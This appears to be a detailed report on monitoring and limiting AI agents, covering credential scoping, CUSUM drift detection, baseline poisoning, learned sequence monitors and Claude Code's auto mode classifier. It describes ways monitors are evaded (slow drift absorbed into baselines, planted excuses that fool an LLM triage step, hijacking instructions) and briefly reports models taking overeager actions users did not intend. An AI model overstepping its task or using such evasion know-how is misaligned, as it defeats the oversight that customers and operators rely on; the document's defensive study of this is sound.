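Some security specialists want to go further and abolish standing access, so that an agent has no permissions between tasks. NIST's advice points in that direction. According to Biometric Update, the agency recommends that organisations issue agents' credentials dynamically, restrict them to the intended recipient, and make them valid only for as long as necessary.

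For the support agent, this could mean the short-lived, per-email identity described earlier, with access limited to the customer who sent the email. But nobody is there at 3 a.m. to approve the request, so a program has to issue the token. That program needs some basis for deciding that this agent may have one, such as a refresh token, a private key, or an entry on a SPIRE server. Whichever the retailer chooses has to stay valid overnight, so the agent still has standing permission to request access.

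Under the proposal, the mail system could start a new copy of the agent for each email and give it a token, so the agent itself wouldn't need any lasting permission. This would suit the invoice agent well. But the mail system would then hold the lasting permission, and an attacker who took over that system could start as many agents as they liked.

Moving the permission is still worthwhile. The entry on a SPIRE server isn't a secret, so a thief who copied it couldn't use it elsewhere. The program that issues the tokens can also enforce rules that the customer database can't. Suppose it issues a token only when an email has arrived, only for that sender's records, and no more than 30 times an hour. An intruder who controlled the agent and could invent emails from any customer would need about 139 days to copy 100,000 customer records. With a standing token for the whole database, this might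 take a few minutes.

However, the rules have to fit the work. A customer who writes from a new address, or asks about an order placed by a relative, needs the agent to look beyond the sender's own records. Loosening the rule for such cases also makes it easier for an attacker to reach other people's records. If the issuing program breaks down, every agent that depends on it stops working.

### Attackers who use the agent's own machine

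All of these checks look for a stolen credential used in the wrong place or without the right key, so an intruder who works from the victim's own systems can pass them. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and ran AI agents there. The traffic came from legitimate addresses, and the attacker collected thousands of credentials for outside services in less than six hours.

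Elastic reported something similar on employees' computers, where intruders who already had access ran commands through installed AI applications. An Elastic executive told Help Net Security that an attacker's activity through such an agent "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

An intruder who controlled the support agent's server would make calls from an allowed address and could sign them with the agent's key, even if the key never left the hardware that stores it. SPIRE might issue the agent's identity to the intruder's programs, and refresh token rotation would not detect the intruder as long as only the agent renewed the tokens.

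The checks also miss a misdirected or overreaching agent, because the real agent sends its requests from the right server with the right key.

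## Detecting change in activity that never stops

An intruder working from the support agent's own server can pass every check on addresses and keys, but will probably still change how much the agent does. Suppose the intruder copies customer records at 20 calls an hour on top of the agent's usual 120. Monitoring software can look for the increase by comparing each hour's calls with the baseline. But the agent never stops, so the software has to repeat the comparison indefinitely, and each comparison could raise a false alarm.

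### False alarms at 2,880 calls a day

Suppose a company has 500 employees who each log in once a day, and its software flags 0.1% of harmless logins. It would raise an average of one false alarm every two days. Now suppose the company also runs 500 support agents that average two calls a minute each, and scores every call using a rule with the same false-alarm rate. It would score 1.44 million calls a day and get 1,440 false alarms, or one a minute.

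Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

```
share real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

p is the share of events that belong to an attack, d is the share of attack events that the rule catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose d is 90%, and an attacker gets into one employee's account and one agent every 100 days. The attack on the employee involves one login, and the attack on the agent 100 calls.

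| Over 100 days | Employees' logins | Agents' calls |
|---|---|---|
| Events scored | 50,000 | 144 million |
| Events in the attack | 1 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 0.9 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 144,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 57 | 1 in 1,600 |

For half of the agents' alarms to be real, the rule could wrongly flag only about one call in 1.6 million.

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 2000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) writes that the data-mining methods popular at the time were unworkable because they couldn't get the false-alarm rate below about one in a thousand, the rate used in the example above. He thinks the field still has no clear idea how low the rate has to be.

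*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the problem in a simulated company with 200 people and 23 software services. Baselines for each person, device and service caught 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale limited false alarms to the ten highest-scoring a day, the baselines caught 7% of the attacks. With ten times the people and traffic, false alarms rose to 2,700 a day.

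Scoring each call separately also wastes information. The 90 real alarms in the example all concern one agent, which normally produces about three false alarms a day. Anyone counting alarms per agent would notice the increase, so it makes sense to add up the evidence about each agent over time.

### The cumulative sum test

Factories have long used the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, to notice when a machine starts to drift. For the support agent, the software counts the calls in each hour, x_t, and calculates:

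```
z_t = (x_t − mean) / standard deviation
S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)
alarm when S_t > h
```

The agent makes 120 calls an hour on average. Suppose the standard deviation is 20, so an hour with 140 calls has a z of 1. The software subtracts the allowance k every hour so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises setting k to half the increase you want to detect, measured in standard deviations. The retailer wants to detect 20 extra calls, or one standard deviation, so k is 0.5. The alarm level h is 5. Since S can't fall below zero, a quiet night doesn't hide a later rise.

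In this invented example, S is zero when the thief starts:

| Hour | Calls | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 130 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 160 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 140 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 170 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 130 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 110 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 150 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 160 | 2.0 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No single hour looks alarming, so a rule that flags any hour with more than 180 calls, three standard deviations above the mean, would have missed the thief.

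Statisticians describe such a test by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. This should be long while the activity is unchanged, when it is the interval between false alarms, and short after a change, when it is the detection delay.

With 20 extra calls, z averages 1 and the software subtracts 0.5, so S rises by about 0.5 an hour and reaches 5 after about 10 hours. A table published by SAS, a statistical software company, gives a delay of 10.38 hours and, for the same settings, 930.89 hours (about 39 days) between false alarms.

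If the agent's workload varies more, with a standard deviation of 40, the same increase of 20 calls is only half a standard deviation. Then z averages 0.5, the software subtracts 0.5, and S has no upward trend. Random variation still takes S past 5, after an average of 38.01 hours according to SAS's table.

The textbook chapter gives 465 hours between false alarms, half of SAS's figure, because its version also raises an alarm when activity falls. The retailer may want that too, since a sudden drop could mean that the agent has broken down. The chapter compares this version with the three-standard-deviation rule. With a standard deviation of 20 calls, the average delays are:

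| Extra calls an hour | Cumulative sum | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 hours | 155 hours |
| 20 | 10.4 hours | 44 hours |
| 40 | 4.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 60 | 2.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 hour |

The simple rule detects large jumps faster, so the chapter notes that people often run both. Neither would have stopped the bulk export at Cloudflare, which finished in under four minutes.

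A thief who makes fewer extra calls an hour also makes more in total before the alarm. At 20 extra calls an hour, the average total is about 208. At 10 an hour it is 380, and at 5 an hour it is 708, spread over six days.

For 500 agents, the test produces about 13 false alarms a day instead of 1,440, which makes the workload manageable. Raising h to 6 cuts that to about five a day and adds two hours to the delay. But with one theft every 100 days, staff would still see roughly 470 false alarms for each real one.

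### What the calculation assumes

These figures assume that the retailer knows the agent's true mean and standard deviation. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) criticizes classic methods for this kind of assumption and describes them as impractical for the text that generative AI receives and produces. Call counts are much simpler than text, but errors in the estimates still matter. If the software uses a standard deviation of 20 when the true figure is 40, SAS's table implies a false alarm about every 27 hours instead of every 39 days.

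Daily variation in activity is a common cause of wrong estimates. An average of 120 calls an hour might come from 40 at 3 a.m. and 200 at noon, so a single baseline for the whole day would hide a thief at night. Canale tested this on 39 simulated cases of bulk data copying. Baselines for each hour of the day found 29 cases without adding any false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24, and all ten of their false alarms came from nightly backups.

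The published figures are also calculated as if each hour were independent of the last. A product recall breaks this assumption because it increases calls all day, and the test will raise an alarm as it would for a thief. The retailer can reduce this problem by monitoring calls per email instead of calls per hour. A recall that triples emails leaves this ratio at about four, whereas a thief who adds 20 calls without any emails raises it to about 4.7.

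When a misdirected agent makes two extra customer lookups, that hour's total rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so detecting them requires looking at the order and meaning of the agent's actions.

### The METR key theft

The theft of METR's API key in March 2026 went unnoticed for three weeks (METR, 2026). A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server protected by a Google login. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. The attacker took the key and installed a credential for returning to the server.

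The model's developer had given METR the stolen credits for free. METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice:

- Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). They were also used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which didn't reflect high usage.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the data on requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a limit.
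- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget would run out, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The $600,000 of stolen usage averaged about $28,600 a day over three weeks. METR hasn't published its normal usage, but if its daily usage had a standard deviation of $57,000, the theft would have raised the daily average by half a standard deviation. A cumulative sum test on daily totals would then have taken 38 days on average to detect the increase, longer than the theft lasted.

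METR eventually found that the increase didn't come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It could have made this comparison earlier by checking usage against a list of planned evaluations. Afterwards, it added spending alerts to keys where possible, worked to remove alerts that were only noise, and set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys. It also extended its logging and shortened the lifetime of its credentials.

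At a small company with steady usage, a similar theft was obvious. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI models were billed about $82,000 for two days. The company could see that something was wrong without a statistical test, but it still needed a way to stop the spending.

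### Baselines that absorb an attack

An agent's normal workload changes, so many monitors keep updating their baselines. A thief can exploit this by increasing their activity slowly enough for the baseline to adjust, which security researchers call poisoning the baseline.

Suppose the retailer's software recalculates the mean every day from the previous seven days. A thief with the agent's token raises the call rate by one call an hour every two days. The mean lags the actual rate by about two calls an hour, or a tenth of a standard deviation. At that gap, the test raises an alarm about every 17 days, instead of every 39 days without a thief, and staff who investigate find an hour that looks much like the rest of the week. After 120 days the thief is making 60 extra calls an hour, or 1,440 a day. With a fixed baseline, the same thief would probably have set off an alarm within about two weeks.

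The retailer could keep two baselines, a recent one to catch sudden changes and an older one, checked by staff, to catch slow changes. As the business grows, the older baseline will trigger more alarms, so somebody has to approve a new one from time to time. If they approve it without much thought, the thief's calls could become part of the new baseline.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start if the thief was already active when the software learned it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem, with no attacker involved, in monitoring the quality of chatbots' answers. Quality began to decline from the first turn of a conversation, before the software had learned what normal quality looked like. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detection test caught only 6.7% of the changes, barely more than chance.

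### Updates to the model or its tools

Many changes in an agent's activity are legitimate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists causes including new kinds of users, new documents for the model to search, and updates to the model or its tools. A new model might check each customer's order history twice, raising the support agent's calls by a quarter overnight.

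Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested how well a monitor's baseline holds up when the agent's model changes. At each step, the monitor ran cumulative sum tests on the agent's text, the model's confidence in its word choices, and the agent's tool calls. It learned only from healthy runs. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another with the same task and tools, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated healthy runs from failed ones about as well as chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 89% of the time.

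Recalibrating takes little computing time, since Dubey's monitor learns a baseline in 1.7 seconds. Getting healthy runs for it to learn from is harder, because staff have to be reasonably sure that nothing went wrong in them.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, discarding its baseline, and reinstating it only after new tests have established another. For the support agent, this would leave customers without answers during the tests. If the vendor announces updates in advance, the retailer could avoid most of the interruption by testing the new model on copies of old emails first. *Recursive Governance* notes that a company's ordinary change procedures don't catch a provider's release, because the company hasn't changed anything.

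### New agents and their peers

A new agent has no history to compare its activity with. After one day, the retailer has only 24 hourly counts for the support agent, and their average is typically off by about four calls. If the estimate is 115 instead of 120, a false alarm is expected every six days instead of every 39, according to SAS's table. One day of data also can't show how weekends differ. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that detecting slow change requires baselines that last from one session to the next, and that current software for running agents doesn't keep them.

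When an identity has too little history, monitoring software can use data from similar identities. Canale's software first looks for at least five earlier observations of the same identity reading the same table at the same hour of the day. If it finds fewer, it uses observations from other hours, then from other tables that the identity reads, and finally from other identities that read the same table. An agent that exists for only three days to set up a new employee may never have a baseline of its own, but the company can compare it with the agents that set up the previous 50 employees.

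*ProvAgent* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this comparison. It converts each program's recorded behaviour into a point in a mathematical space and draws a boundary around the normal points for each type of identity. It raises an alarm if a program falls outside the boundary for its type or behaves more like a different type. The support agent could fail both tests if it started to behave like a backup program.

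Comparing an agent with its peers also helps to distinguish updates from thefts. If 500 agents that use the same model all become 25% busier at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the vendor has probably changed something. If only one does, staff should investigate that agent. The comparison can mislead when a thief takes tokens from the vendor, as happened with Drift, because the thief could raise the activity of many customers' agents together, which might look like an update.

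A company can also make the test temporarily more sensitive by starting S at half the alarm level instead of zero, as the textbook chapter describes. This cuts the average delay in detecting an increase of one standard deviation from 10.4 hours to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 hours to 430. The higher starting value would suit the first hours after a theft, when the retailer has replaced the agent's credentials but isn't sure that the intruder has gone.

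### Limits that need no baseline

A hard limit on spending or volume doesn't depend on the agent's past activity, so a thief can't raise it by increasing activity gradually. It also works from the agent's first day. Assuming the thief spent at a steady rate, Google would have ended the theft after about 18 minutes if it had cut off the Mexican developers' key at $500.

A limit works best when the company sets it separately for each key. METR's stolen key belonged to its general account for public models, where large bills were normal. A separate key for the researcher's own project would have had much lower normal spending, so $28,600 a day would have exceeded almost any limit set for it. In October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores developers' keys for AI models, and some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode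 breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock, which sells security testing, recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap that the provider enforces. This advice would also have helped METR if its provider had offered such a cap.

For the support agent, money is a poor measure of harm, and so is the number of calls, because one call can return a single record or the whole database. The retailer would do better to limit how many different customers the agent can look up each day. The agent handles about 720 emails a day, so a daily limit of 1,000 customers would leave a thief at most 280, and copying 100,000 customers' records would take almost a year.

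A limit also stops legitimate work. If a product recall tripled the number of emails, the agent would reach its limit of 1,000 customers before noon and stop answering on the day customers needed it most. The retailer could have the software send an alert at 800 customers to someone with the authority to raise the limit. At night, the retailer would need either a person on call or a higher limit, which would also let a thief do more before being stopped.

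### Hand-written rules and anomaly alerts

Some security specialists doubt that looking for unusual activity works well. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control. An AI security engineer who had worked on threat detection described years of attempts to automatically flag unusual server and browser activity, and said "we never really succeeded at that". In the engineer's experience, signatures, rules that people write to match known attacks, had worked better.

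An AI safety researcher in the same study argued that anomaly detection is the best available way to find previously unseen threats. Signatures have to be based on earlier examples, and there are few examples of attacks on AI agents. The researcher conceded that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity.

Canale's simulation gives some support to both of them:

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found with ten false alarms a day |
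|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Those rules and baselines combined | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Rules did far better than baselines once they had exceptions for harmless activity, but they were useless without those exceptions. When Canale tested ten types of attack written after the rules, the share that the rules found fell from 85% to 22%. The share found by rules and baselines together fell from 97% to 30%, so adding baselines recovered only a little of what the rules missed on the new attacks.

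The combined method treats each alarm as weak evidence. It gives less weight to a rule that fires often, and then combines the weights:

```
w = s / (1 + f/10)
r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)
```

Here s is the alarm's score, f is how many times a day the rule fires, and r is the risk assigned to the agent. Suppose the cumulative sum test fires 13 times a day across 500 agents, and its alarm for the support agent has a score of 0.5, which gives it a weight of about 0.22. Suppose a program with an unfamiliar name also uses the agent's token, and the rule that detects this fires once a day with a score of 0.7, which gives it a weight of about 0.64. Neither reaches Canale's alarm level of 0.7 alone, but together they give a risk of 0.72. The risk halves every six hours, so old evidence soon counts for little. The best version also passes some of the risk on to connected identities, such as the manager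 whose permission the agent uses.

These results come from a simulation in which every system keeps good logs. On real login records from a US national laboratory, with only one source of data, Canale's methods found almost none of the staged attacks when false alarms were kept to an acceptable number.

A company could also have a language model read the alarms and close those it classifies as false. In one of Canale's tests, this removed about 90% of the false alarms but hid 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Attackers could make this worse by writing a plausible excuse into a field they controlled, such as a note that an engineering team had authorised a debugging program. Canale got better results by sending the highest-risk alarms straight to staff and letting the model close only the others. Over three simulations, this cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a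 day without losing any detected attacks. In three new simulations, however, the model closed every alarm for four attacks.

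## Judging whether an agent's actions fit its job

For a typical email, the support agent reads the message, looks up the sender, fetches a receipt or manual, and sends a reply. At 30 emails an hour, that makes 120 calls. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent spend each hour reading 118 old tickets, saving them to a file, and mailing the file to an outside address. That is also 120 calls, so the cumulative sum test would not detect the change. Anyone who saw the list of calls would notice at once, because no customer's question requires reading 118 other people's tickets. Monitoring software can make a similar judgment by checking what the agent does, in what order, and whether that suits its job.

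### Rules that depend on earlier calls

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules for agents by what a monitor has to know to apply them. For the support agent, the rules might be:

| What the rule depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| the current call alone | never create an inbox rule |
| earlier calls in the same task | send replies only to the address that wrote in |
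| how long ago an earlier call happened | open a customer's record only within ten minutes of reading that customer's email |
| the meaning of the text | answer only what the customer asked |

Software can check all of these rules mechanically except the one about meaning. But if the log doesn't show which email each call belongs to, only the inbox rule is easy to check. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs don't necessarily provide enough evidence.

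The rule about replies would stop the agent from sending out the file of tickets. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a more general check, which records where each value in a call came from and blocks actions that don't match known legitimate runs. It could distinguish an address in the customer database from one in the text of an email. However, if a customer emails the agent her accountant's address and asks it to send her receipt there, the check might block this reasonable request.

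### Learning the usual order from logs

Somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and an agent with many tools needs a lot of them. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, derive the rules from records of normal runs instead. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The method works like this:

1. A gateway, a server that relays the agent's calls to its tools, records each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls. The method doesn't need the agent's prompts or its reasoning, which a company often can't get from a vendor.
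2. Software arranges the tools in levels according to how early they appear in normal runs. The clinic agent always fetches a list of symptoms before it asks for a recommended department, so those tools go on separate levels. The tools for orthopaedics and psychiatry can come in either order, so they share a level.
3. The software splits each run into short chains. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one chain that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
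4. A language model turns each chain into a rule, then merges similar rules. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
5. When a new run arrives, the software checks whether each chain has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rule hold. The software flags the run if either check fails.

For the support agent, reading 118 tickets and then mailing a file would probably be an unfamiliar chain of actions. Sending one customer a reply about another customer's order would follow the usual chain but fail the check on conditions.

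Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on one that submits a car manufacturer's purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs, 150 runs with an unfamiliar and malicious sequence, and 150 with a familiar sequence that made no sense, such as a patient with back pain sent to psychiatry. As a baseline, they had five language models judge the runs without the learned rules. The table shows the share of runs that each model judged correctly.

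| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 96.5% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.8% | 94.7% | 73.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 94.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.3% | 89.2% | 67.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.8% | 78.7% | 67.9% | 74.8% |

The rules helped most with familiar sequences that made no sense. On the purchasing agent, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of these 150 runs without the rules and 130 with them. *TrajAD* (2026) also reports that general-purpose models struggle to recognise abnormal runs. When the runs were not split into chains, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 42% because the rules mixed up visits to different departments.

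Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on a working agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers planted instructions that disturbed the order of the agent's steps, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 affected runs. Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

These tests all cover misdirected agents or users who asked an agent for something outside its purpose. None of them covers a thief with a stolen token or an agent that exceeded its task on its own. TraceAegis might well miss the merger of the father's and son's records, because looking up a customer who complains of duplicate messages and then editing the record is a normal sequence of actions.

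### How far the results carry over

The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent imply that it flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs, or 3.3%. At that rate, the support agent's 720 daily emails would produce about 24 false alarms a day. Both test agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, whereas customers can ask the support agent for almost anything. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. The retailer would have to collect normal runs separately for the support agent and the invoice agent, and collect more whenever a developer added a tool.

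Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed evaluations of eleven such detectors, including TraceAegis. Attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test runs, far more than a company would see. Abbasi and colleagues then measured three effects using several simple detectors they built, so the results don't directly show how TraceAegis would perform.

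When attacks are rare, even a detector that usually ranks them above normal runs can raise mostly false alerts. One detector ranked a hijacked run above a normal one 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every real one. Its false alert rate also depended on which normal runs were in the test. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of a set chosen to be difficult.

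New tools also caused false alarms. The same detector flagged 19% of harmless runs when the tools were familiar, but 66% when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, as if each were new. For a detector that read the sequence of tool names, the false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept that detector's rate between 5% and 7%, so developers can largely prevent this failure.

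Detectors did even worse when the data set changed. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. Every detector did about as well as chance. One that read the full text of each run ranked 99.6% of pairs of runs correctly when they trained it on AgentDojo, but only 52% when they trained it on AgentDrift. Five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, so the detector had probably learned to recognise the test's wording instead of a hijacked agent's behaviour. A retailer that bought a detector with high published scores would still have to test it on its own agents' logs.

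### Behaviour that contradicts an identity

A monitor can also check whether a program behaves like the program it is supposed to be. *ProvAgent* defines the limits of normal behaviour for each type of identity, using a program's name as its identity. It takes its data from an operating system's audit log, which records which programs read which files, started other programs or opened network connections. If a program called nginx, which is a web server, starts to behave like find, which searches for files, the software raises an alarm that names both programs, so staff can see the reason for it.

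The researchers tested this on logs from exercises run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which attackers broke into computers while ordinary work went on. In one set of logs from 2018, 118 of about 699,000 logged items (programs, files and connections) were part of attacks.

| System | Attack items found, of 118 | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 115 | 394,906 |
| Threatrace | 88 | 671,883 |
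| ProvAgent | 71 | 6,574 |
| OCR-APT | 39 | 121,339 |
| Flash | 22 | 32,082 |
| Orthrus | 8 | 0 |
| Kairos | 4 | 0 |

ProvAgent offers a better compromise than the other systems, but only about one in 94 of its alarms was real. On one computer in another data set, it found just 102 of 2,905 attack items. Many false alarms came from programs that look alike at this level of detail, such as sleep, which waits, and mv, which moves files.

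ProvAgent then passes the alarms to four language-model agents. One compares each alarm with similar harmless activity, another traces related events, a third looks for gaps in the resulting account, and the last writes a report. For one attack, the initial detection found 3 of the 10 documented signs, and the investigation raised this to 8. In a test without the harmless examples, the agents treated almost every oddity as an attack and kept expanding the investigation until they ran out of computing resources. Language models, like statistical tests, apparently need a record of normal activity for comparison.

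These exercises involved outsiders breaking into a computer, which doesn't exactly match any of the three kinds of agent failure. The method could help against an intruder who works from the support agent's own server and so passes the checks on addresses and keys. If the intruder used the agent's program to search the disk, the program's behaviour would no longer match its name. A misdirected agent would be harder to catch this way, because harmful and helpful database edits look almost the same at the operating-system level. Like other baselines, this one needs clean activity to learn from. It also needs identities narrow enough to indicate each agent's job, and many agents run simply as "python".

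### Activity that no person could keep up

Comparing behaviour with identity also helps when a program uses a person's account. Suppose a thief's script logs in as an employee every ten minutes, day and night. A statistical detector may flag the jump on the first day, but if it keeps updating its baseline, 144 logins a day will eventually count as normal, even though the employee would have to go without sleep for weeks to make them. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) argue that existing detectors can't reason about this kind of implausibility, and they test whether language models can.

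They set up several virtual computers on a laptop, used one to attack another through its login system, and condensed hundreds of log events into 75 short scenarios. They labelled 24 as normal and 51 as anomalous, including 20 borderline cases. One borderline scenario reads "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP" (SSH is a way of logging in to a computer remotely). They compared three methods:

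- Wazuh, a security monitoring system, applied fixed rules to the login records.
- OpenSearch, a search and analysis system, looked for statistical changes in measures taken from the records.
- Three language models read each written scenario with a severity scale and a list of seven signs of non-human activity. They had to return a classification, a score and a reason in a fixed format.

| Method | Accuracy | Anomalies found, of 51 | Normal scenarios flagged, of 24 | Borderline anomalies found, of 20 |
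|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 45 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.3% | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Wazuh's rules | 52.0% | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenSearch's statistics | 49.3% | 13 | 0 | 3 |

Llama found 80% of the borderline anomalies, compared with 20% for the rules and 15% for the statistics. But the comparison favoured the models, because they read summaries in which someone had already connected the relevant events, while Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the log data. The summaries may account for much of the models' advantage, and Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that they didn't test the models without the seven signs.

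Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most scenarios were anomalies. A program that called everything an anomaly would have scored 68%, well above both conventional systems. With only 24 normal scenarios, Llama's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. The experiment covered outsiders trying to get into a computer, which is most similar to an attack with a stolen credential, and it included no AI agents.

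The seven signs would be a problem for a retailer that runs agents legitimately, because its support agent shows several of them on an ordinary day.

| Sign of non-human activity | The support agent |
|---|---|
| no daily break | works at every hour |
| unusually regular timing | renews its tokens every hour |
| the same sequence repeated | makes much the same four calls for most emails |
| very fast actions | can make several calls within seconds |
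| retries at exact intervals | yes, if its developer set a fixed delay |
| impossible travel | yes, if copies run in distant data centres |
| changing addresses, identical software | yes, if the host moves it between servers |

Henshaw and Karmakar's severity scale classes behaviour that strongly suggests "automation or misuse" as an anomaly and legitimate system activity as normal, so the model has to be told which identities belong to agents. Signs of automation are still useful for monitoring a human account, as with the twice-daily renewals in the EvilTokens attacks. They stop being useful if employees let agents work under their own logins, because a script in the account could then be the employee's own assistant. For an agent's account, the retailer needs signs that relate to the agent's job, such as a reply sent when no email has arrived.

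### Asking a language model about each action

Language models can also judge an agent's actions as they happen. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a language-model prompt that Meta published. The model receives the user's original request and a list of the agent's steps, then decides whether the newest step serves a purpose other than the user's. It doesn't see what the tools returned, so it never reads instructions planted there.

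AlignmentCheck needed no training on either data set, and it ranked 93% of AgentDojo pairs correctly, while the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance there. Its alerts were still unreliable. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of normal ones, so if 2% of runs were attacks, about one alert in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 4% of normal runs, and about one alert in three would be real at the same attack rate, but it flagged 31% of harmless runs on AgentDrift. These tests covered only misdirected agents.

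AlignmentCheck's test doesn't suit the support agent very well, because the "user" who makes each request is a customer, and the customer may be the attacker. If a customer emails to ask for other people's addresses, an agent that sends them is doing what the user wanted. The monitor would have to compare the agent's actions with the retailer's description of the job instead of the user's request.

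The clearest evidence about overreaching agents comes from Claude Code's auto mode, in which language models, instead of the developer, decide whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic built it partly because its models had sometimes taken initiative in ways that users didn't intend. gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's results for the first stage alone and for the whole system:

| Test | First stage | Whole system |
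|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The whole system raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than twice as many harmful actions. There were only 52 real overeager actions, so the true share missed could be from about 8% to 30%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* notes that Anthropic itself says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

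Human review isn't always careful, however. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through prompts. According to Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 937. The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but the decline fits NIST's warning about people who click "allow" without thinking.

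### Time, cost and unusable answers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens for each call. These matter little to a single developer but would add up for a company with many agents. Checks also take time. Llama took 1.86 seconds per scenario in Henshaw and Karmakar's experiment. If a company's 500 support agents made 1.44 million calls a day and each check took that long, the company would need 31 checks running in parallel around the clock.

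The company could save most of this by checking only calls that send or change something. It could also let cheaper software choose what a model examines, as ProvAgent does. The language-model part of ProvAgent cost as little as $0.06 per day of logs with DeepSeek-V3.2, but about $3 on another data set with GPT-5.2.

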